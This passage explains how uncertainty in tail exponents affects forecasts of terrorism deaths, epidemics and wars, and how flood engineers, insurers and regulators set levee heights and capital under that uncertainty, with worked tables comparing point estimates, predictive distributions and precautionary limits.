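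One reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), fitted a generalized Pareto distribution instead. Its estimated chance of an attack as large as 11 September was 8.9% with a threshold of 10 deaths, 1% with a threshold of 50 and almost zero with a threshold of 100. One reason to use a high threshold is that attacks with ten deaths may have little in common with one that kills thousands. But only 33 attacks other than 11 September killed more than 100 people, and samples of that size made the tail of daily rainfall look too thin.

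Leaving out the largest event also matters more at high thresholds. Adding 11 September back to the data lowers the alpha of a pure power law by less than 1% with 994 attacks, but by about 10% with 33. The figure of almost zero therefore reflects both a small sample and the deliberate removal of its largest event. But the power law doesn't fit the largest attacks perfectly either. With an alpha of 1.4, there should have been about four attacks with 500 deaths or more, and there were two, including 11 September.

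Another reply, by Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) under the same title, tested the intervals. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 attacks from each of three known distributions and applied the published method to them, once with a fixed threshold and once with an estimated one. In four of the six tests, the 90% intervals contained the true probability about as often as they should, but in the other two they contained it only 64% and 71% of the time. One of those two used data from a generalized Pareto distribution, for which the method chose thresholds that were too low and estimated tails that were too heavy.

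Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as deadly as 11 September between 2012 and 2021. If attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance was 46% with the power law, 31% with the stretched exponential and 19% with the lognormal. No such attack happened, but the chance of that was 54% even with the power law, so the outcome barely helps to choose between the tails.

### How much depends on the exponent and the cap

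The next table shows four of these forecasts recalculated with plug-in formulas, at the estimated alpha and at both ends of its 95% interval. The two means are calculated with the fitted scale held fixed, which somewhat exaggerates their ranges.

| Forecast | At the estimated alpha | Across the interval for alpha | With twice the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean deaths in a conflict above 145,000 (rescaled) | 30 million | 15–54 million | 40 million |
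| Mean deaths in an epidemic above 200,000 | 57 million | 3–270 million | 75 million |
| Chance per century of an interstate war as deadly as the Second World War | 37% | 14–74% | 37% |
| Chance in 40 years of an attack as deadly as 11 September | 32% | 12–69% | 32% |

The cap affects only the means. Doubling it raises them by about 30%, and plausible caps differ by less than a factor of two. When Cirillo and Taleb raised their cap from 7.2 to 9 billion people, the mean for conflicts rose by 9%. The exponent affects all the results, especially those for epidemics, where 25 events leave a range whose top is about 90 times its bottom.

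Averaging over the error in xi is most useful for the epidemics. If that error follows a bell curve with the published standard error, averaging raises the mean from 57 million to about 80 million. For the 331 conflicts, it raises the mean by only 4%. For terrorism, the choice of distribution and threshold changes the estimate far more than averaging over alpha does, moving it from almost zero to more than 50%.

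The number of events per year can matter as much as the tail exponent. In Marani and colleagues' model, the expected interval between epidemics as intense as the Spanish flu was 91 years around 1918 and is 400 years now, although the exponent is the same. Clauset and Woodard's power-law forecast for 2012 to 2021 is 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 46% with 2,000 and 94% with 10,000. The number of deadly attacks in their database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, so ten-year forecasts would be very uncertain even if the exponent were known exactly.

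## Which exponent to use when setting a safety limit

Whoever sets the height of a levee or the amount of an insurer's capital must choose a single figure even though the exponent is uncertain. Suppose again that ten events above a threshold of 1 give an estimated exponent of 1.5, and that we want a limit that one event in a thousand will exceed. The last column of the table gives the chance that the next event exceeds each limit, averaged over all possible exponents, weighted by how plausible each is given the ten events.

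| Approach | Question it answers | Limit | Chance that the next event exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate (1.5) | Which exponent makes these ten events most probable? | 100 | 0.52% |
| Unbiased exponent (1.35) | Which estimate equals the true exponent on average? | 167 | 0.34% |
| Unbiased limit | Which limit equals the true limit on average? | 21 | 2.3% |
| Predictive distribution | Which limit will one new event in a thousand exceed? | 761 | 0.10% |
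| Lower end of the 90% interval (0.81) | Which limit is high enough in 95% of samples? | 4,900 | 0.03% |
| Lowest exponent considered possible (here 0.5) | How heavy could the far tail be? | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

With the point estimate, which is the default choice, events exceed the limit about five times as often as intended. A "bias-corrected" limit can be either higher or lower. Removing the bias from the exponent raises the limit to 167, while removing it from the limit itself, as Opdyke recommends for bank capital, lowers the limit to 21. Neither correction is designed to achieve the stated failure rate.

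Gerrard and Tsanakas recommend the predictive distribution, as do Jewson and colleagues, because its limits fail exactly as often as stated. But most of those limits are several times too high. The lowest-exponent limit, which follows Taleb's argument about the far tail, is higher still and depends on the lowest exponent the analyst considers. Taleb's practical advice, though, is to limit exposure so that the exponent matters less.

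### The expected probability debate

American flood engineers usually design for the 100-year flood, the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. They estimate it by fitting a distribution to the largest flow of each year, often from only a few decades of records. They have argued for decades about whether the design flood should allow for uncertainty in the fitted curve.

The proposed allowance goes back to a 1960 paper by Leo Beard. It is simplest when the logarithms of the yearly floods follow a normal distribution. Let m and s be their mean and standard deviation in a record of n years. The usual estimate puts the logarithm of the 100-year flood at m + 2.33s. But if we subtract m from the logarithm of next year's flood and divide by s × √(1 + 1/n), the result follows a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal.

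When an engineer estimates the 100-year flood from 16 years of data, the chance that next year's flood exceeds the estimate is about 2%, twice what the engineer intended. Stedinger (1983), in *Design events with specified flood risk*, also finds that the estimated 100-year flood is on average the 50-year flood. With 16 events from an exact power law, it is on average the 57-year flood.

Replacing 2.33 with 2.68 restores the 1%. If s is 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, this makes the design flood 28% larger. Engineers call this replacement the expected probability adjustment. In this case it gives the same limit as the Bayesian predictive distribution with the standard prior.

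Bulletin 17B (1982), the federal guide to flood frequency, describes the adjustment but treats the choice to make it as "a policy decision beyond the scope of this guide". Engineers who made it were to use the published values for the normal distribution, apply them as the last step and label the curve as adjusted. According to the bulletin, engineers used the adjustment mostly for design floods and for estimates of annual damage.

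Those two uses turned out to require different estimates. The Corps judges a levee by comparing its cost with the reduction in expected annual damage, which is the average yearly loss over floods of every size. Arnell (1989), in *Expected Annual Damages and Uncertainties in Flood Frequency Estimation*, simulated flood records with a fixed relationship between flow and damage, and found that damage estimates from short records had a highly skewed distribution. Expected probability can overstate the damage because a town floods at a fixed height, and predictive forecasts of the chance of exceeding a fixed height are too high on average. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against the method in 1995 because this bias makes levees look like better investments than they are.

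Two papers in a 1997 journal issue defended the Corps. Beard (1997), in *Estimating Flood Frequency and Average Annual Damage*, objected that the Council had studied samples from one population with one fixed damage function, whereas the Corps deals with many rivers. *Estimating Expected Annual Damage for Levee Retrofits* used a damage model that required estimates to be right on average across many projects. In its simulations, expected probability was unbiased and the Council's preferred estimator was biased.

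That defence holds if engineers set each levee's height from its own river's record, because the chance of exceeding that height is then exactly the stated one, but it doesn't hold for every collection of rivers. Suppose half have an exponent of 1.2 and half have 1.8, and every town floods at 1,000 times the threshold. The true chance averages 12.8 in 100,000, but predictive estimates from ten events per river would average more than 80. Stedinger's *Expected Probability and Annual Damage Estimators*, in the same issue, shows that the Corps's newer simulation methods amount to expected probability in simple cases. In each round, those methods randomly draw a new flood curve from those the data allow, and they average the results across rounds.

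### The levee rule and current guidance

In 1993 the Corps and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which sets the rules for federal flood insurance, agreed to certify a levee if the average chance of a flood exceeding it was below 1% a year. The older rule had required a levee to hold the 100-year flood with 3 feet to spare. After several years, some of the newly certified levees turned out to give less protection than the older rule would have, and the agencies dropped the 1% test. The National Research Council's *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) describes these events and argues that the agencies might have avoided the change if they had looked at the uncertainty around the average.

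One example is a stretch of Beargrass Creek in Kentucky. The simulated chance of flooding there in any year ranged from 0.5% to 15.7%, with a median of 5% and an average of 5.5%, or about once in 18 years. Residents could be 90% sure only that the chance was below 11.3%, or about once in nine years. The committee recommended that the Corps report the yearly chance as a table of percentiles like these. A designer can then raise a levee until it reaches, for example, the Council's 90% or 95% confidence of containing the 100-year flood.

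The committee criticised how the Corps averaged over the parameters, but didn't reject averaging itself. It found no theoretical justification for the software's approximation, which came from the expected probability adjustment in Bulletin 17B. It also objected that the software ignored uncertainty in the skew coefficient, which affects the far tail most, and so gave ranges that were too narrow. It wanted a proper Bayesian treatment of all three parameters.

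Using a percentile means choosing a confidence level, and the choice matters a great deal when there are few data. In the ten-event example, the limit is about 1,600 if it must be high enough in 90% of samples and about 4,900 if it must be high enough in 95%.

The current federal guide is *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, known as Bulletin 17C. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which publishes it, requires it for all its own flood-frequency work except on floods smaller than the 10-year flood. For floods rarer than the 100-year flood, the guide recommends collecting historical and geological evidence, improving regional estimates of skew, comparing the results with rainfall models and reporting confidence intervals. These steps don't include an adjustment for expected probability, so the fitted curve remains a point estimate. The Corps's manual *Hydrologic Frequency Analysis*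 does have a section on expected probability. Applying the adjustment is therefore still a policy decision, as it was in 1982.

### Insurance capital

The European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to keep its chance of insolvency over the next year at or below 0.5%. Suppose an insurer faces one loss a year from a power law and has estimated an exponent of 1.5. If it uses the plug-in method, which treats that estimate as exact, it needs capital of 34 times the threshold, whatever the number of past losses. If it uses the predictive distribution, which accounts for uncertainty in the estimate, it needs 105 times the threshold after ten losses, 57 after 20 and 38 after 100. Gerrard and Tsanakas favour the predictive figure, although policyholders pay for the difference through their premiums.

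Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Parameter uncertainty and residual estimation risk*, measure the shortfall in money. Let Y be next year's loss, which is random, and C the capital that the insurer calculates from its past losses. C is random too, because different past losses would have given a different C. They apply the regulator's risk measure, such as the 99.5th percentile, to Y − C. A positive result is the extra capital needed to make the position acceptable. For the 99.5th percentile, the shortfall is zero exactly when 0.5% of losses exceed the capital.

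For power laws, they used the average loss between a high percentile and the 99.7th, because the average of the whole tail can be infinite. The table gives the shortfall when the lower percentile is the 99th, as a share of the required capital minus the average loss.

| True exponent | Past losses | Point estimate | With bootstrap correction | Predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 15.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
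| 10 | 100 | 3.8% | −0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 22.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 100 | 7.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

For the bootstrap correction, the insurer simulates new samples as if its estimated exponent were true, measures the average shortfall and adds that amount to its capital. Both remedies nearly eliminate the shortfall, so an insurer that would rather not choose a prior can use the bootstrap. However, the heaviest tail in these tests has an exponent of 2, and the shortfall grows as the tail gets heavier, so the results are less informative about earthquakes or cyber losses, whose published exponents are often below 1.

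Bignozzi and Tsanakas also object to using confidence intervals for this purpose, because a regulator has no basis for choosing the confidence level. Their measure instead uses the risk preference the regulator has already stated.

An insurer can also reduce the problem by capping its payouts. The next table gives the expected payout per event in the ten-event example.

| Maximum payout per event | Point estimate (1.5) | Predictive distribution | Lowest exponent (0.5) |
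|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 19 |
| none | 3 | infinite | infinite |

With a cap of 10, the premiums based on the point estimate and the predictive distribution differ by only about 8%. Using the lowest exponent still doubles the premium, and the policyholder still bears any loss above the cap.

### Adding information

All of these methods divide up the same ten events differently. More information narrows the gap between them, and some of it already exists.

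Floods leave traces such as gravel bars and scars on trees, and undisturbed ground beside a river shows that no flood has reached it. Bulletin 17C gives the example of the North Platte River in Wyoming, where the largest flood measured at the gauge was 20,000 cubic feet per second and no flood has exceeded 45,000 in the past 7,000 years. At Plum Creek in Colorado, the flood of 1965 was about 35 times as large as the next largest on the gauge, and evidence covering more than 900 years shows how rare such a flood is.

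Evidence about earlier events can outweigh the measured record. Suppose geologists establish that none of about 1,000 earlier events exceeded 100 times the threshold. There would be almost no chance of this if the exponent were 1, and about a 37% chance if it were 1.5. Adding this evidence to the ten measured events lowers the predictive limit for one event in a thousand from 761 to about 55 times the threshold.

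Neighbouring sites are another source of information. For a river with a short record, Bulletin 17C recommends averaging the local skew with a regional value, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. When nobody had assessed the accuracy of a regional estimate of the 100-year flood, Bulletin 17B suggested treating it as worth about ten years of local data.

Sea defences must be designed for very rare sea levels. D'Arcy, Tawn and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation*, studied four British tide gauges. One is at Heysham, which has two nuclear power stations, and nuclear regulators want to know the level that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. The gauge's record covers only 1964 to 2016, and 17% of it is missing. The shape parameter matters most at such rare levels, so D'Arcy and colleagues gave it a prior based on the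 Environment Agency's 2018 analysis of sites around the coast. They report that this significantly reduced the uncertainty in their estimates of the highest levels.

In the running example, a gamma prior centred on an exponent of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24, carries the same weight as 40 extra events. It lowers the predictive limit from 761 to 140 and narrows the 90% range for the true limit from 19–4,900 to 41–370.

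The prior can also be wrong. If it were centred on 2.5 with the same proportional spread, the predictive limit would be 29, and 0.65% of events would exceed it if the true exponent were 1.5. Pooling the data directly carries a similar risk, since a few stormier stations can dominate the pooled tail. D'Arcy and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as sharing only the shape parameter within a group of similar sites, or allowing for uncertainty about which sites belong together.

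### Unequal losses and limited budgets

The precautionary argument for using the low end of the range is that setting a limit too low can do more harm than setting it too high. A levee that is too high wastes money, but one that is too low can flood a town and do irreversible damage. The same ten events illustrate when this argument holds. Suppose each doubling of the limit costs $1 million and only a single event is at stake. The table adds the cost of protection to the expected cost of failure, which is the cost of a failure multiplied by its predictive probability.

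| Approach | Limit | Total if a failure costs $1 billion | Total if a failure costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 100 | $11.9 million | $530 million |
| Predictive distribution | 761 | $10.6 million | $110 million |
| Lower end of the 90% interval | 4,900 | $12.5 million | $39 million |
| Lowest exponent (0.5) | 1,000,000 | $19.9 million | $21 million |

If a failure costs $1 billion, the cheapest limit is about 350, and using the lowest exponent nearly doubles the total cost. If a failure costs $100 billion, the cheapest limit is about 240,000, and using the lowest exponent brings the total cost within 4% of the minimum. A large enough loss therefore justifies limits as high as those from the lowest-exponent rule, because it calls for a failure rate far below one in a thousand. A planner can choose that rate explicitly and still use the predictive distribution, without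 assuming that the exponent is 0.5.

The answer also depends on how the cost of protection rises. If protection costs $10,000 for each unit of size, a limit of a million costs $10 billion. Even with $100 billion at stake, that is more than 100 times the total of about $76 million for the lower end of the 90% interval. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because it would justify spending everything on any risk, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example.

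The case against precaution is strongest when several risks compete for one budget. Suppose a government has $40 million to protect four identical towns, and each doubling of the limit costs $1 million per town. Planning for an exponent of 0.5 costs about $20 million per town, so two towns get a limit of a million and the other two get no protection. Spending $10 million on each town instead gives all four a limit of about 1,000, which the next event has a 0.08% chance of exceeding.
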